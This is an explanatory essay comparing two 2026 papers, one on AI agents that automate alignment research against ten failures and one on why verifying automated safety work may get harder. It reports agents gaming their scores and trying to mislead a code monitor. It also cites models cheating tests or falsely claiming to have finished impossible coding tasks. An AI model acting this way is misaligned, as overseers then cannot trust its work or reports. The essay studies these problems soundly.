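In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated a large part of the research that experiments can check. They asked AI agents to train small language models to avoid each of ten failures, such as deceiving people or giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against a set of rules. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

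The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's result on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks therefore scores 0.4, while one that closes 80 per cent on two and none on the third scores 0. This stops an agent from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

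The best-scoring method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. When Chen and colleagues chose a method for further tests, it also helped larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in difficult conversations and scores what it does. The results were better than the untrained model's in almost every case.

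Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people with experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal, because the people could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. More strikingly, giving the agents a person's idea to start from made no difference to their performance. In this kind of work, people already seem to have little to add once the target is set.

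However, people decided what the agents should aim for. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers had studied them widely and a model in public use might plausibly exhibit them. They also chose the benchmarks, most of which other researchers had built for the purpose, and decided how much loss of general ability would disqualify a method. They defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Someone more worried about chatbots taking the user's side in a quarrel, where there may be no agreed truth, would want a different definition, and the agents might then have found different methods.

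The choice of measure affected the results too. Methods that the agents developed using a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. Both runs did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. On the Petri audit, the new method for power seeking was much better than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. An agent that could see only the benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer the earlier sycophancy method.

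Chen and colleagues found that the agents tried to raise their scores without improving the model in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data or tried to mislead the monitor. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none was the winning method. An AI monitor found the suspicious cases and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them, so the figure includes only cheating that models could recognise.

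In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. This is one study of ten failures, and the same audit was used to guide the work and to evaluate it. Still, it is a clear example of one model doing much of the work of aligning another, after people had decided what the audit should test.

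### Why the checking may become harder

Three months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had published a more pessimistic paper. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They argue that even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work, people could become confident in a safety assessment that is badly wrong.

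Bowkis and colleagues focus their argument on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much a test result reveals about behaviour outside the test and combining many results into a single estimate of risk. People also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find.

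Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. An AI can also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as saving a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could read the name. Some of its arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow. Because many copies of an AI share the same training, they are likely to share the same errors.

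It is easy to underestimate how much a shared mistaken assumption can weaken the combined evidence from several studies. Suppose three studies each have a one in ten chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If the errors all come from the same mistaken assumption, it is one in ten. A reviewer who finds each study sound can still estimate the chance that all three are wrong as a hundred times lower than it is.

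Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often any of this happens, but they cite some evidence that models misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. People can catch most such errors at present, and Bowkis and colleagues are predicting what will happen as the work gets harder to check.

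The institute's paper conflicts less with the work of Chen and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite it and chose tasks on which benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine success. Even so, their experiment has some of the features that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and helped to look for cheating, so a blind spot in the model could have affected all three.

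Scientists have often believed things that were wrong, and further experiments have usually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we can't rely on this here, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. This concern is serious for systems that could do irreversible harm, but it applies much less to a letter-sorting assistant, whose mistakes harm customers but leave the company able to learn from their complaints. The Model Spec has changed many times in response to complaints.

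The institute's paper considers two ways of making AI reliable at tasks people can't judge well. Developers could train it on tasks people can judge and hope that what it learns carries over, or they could break a hard task into parts that are easier to check. Training on easier tasks has the problem of the diamond and the camera, where two systems agree on every case people can check but differ on the rest. Breaking up a task still requires somebody to put the parts back together, which people do badly.

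### Automating the choice of tests

The automated researchers could work only on problems that already had a benchmark. Chen and colleagues consider this a limitation, because a new model may fail in ways nobody has thought to test, and they suggest two ways to automate creating benchmarks too.

One suggestion is to train a model to predict how the next generation of models will fail, based on how developers trained earlier generations and how those went wrong. People would still have had to recognise the earlier failures, but the predicting model would choose what to test next. The other suggestion is a system that builds a full set of tests from a few conversations in which a model did something bad. People would only have to find those conversations instead of designing the benchmark themselves.

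Finding a model's mistakes can be the hardest part. Someone has to notice that the model was wrong, and this may depend on knowledge that is not in the record of the conversation. Anyone who read the log of the woman's assistant sorting orders for beans into the business pile, but had not read the letters, would have thought it had succeeded.
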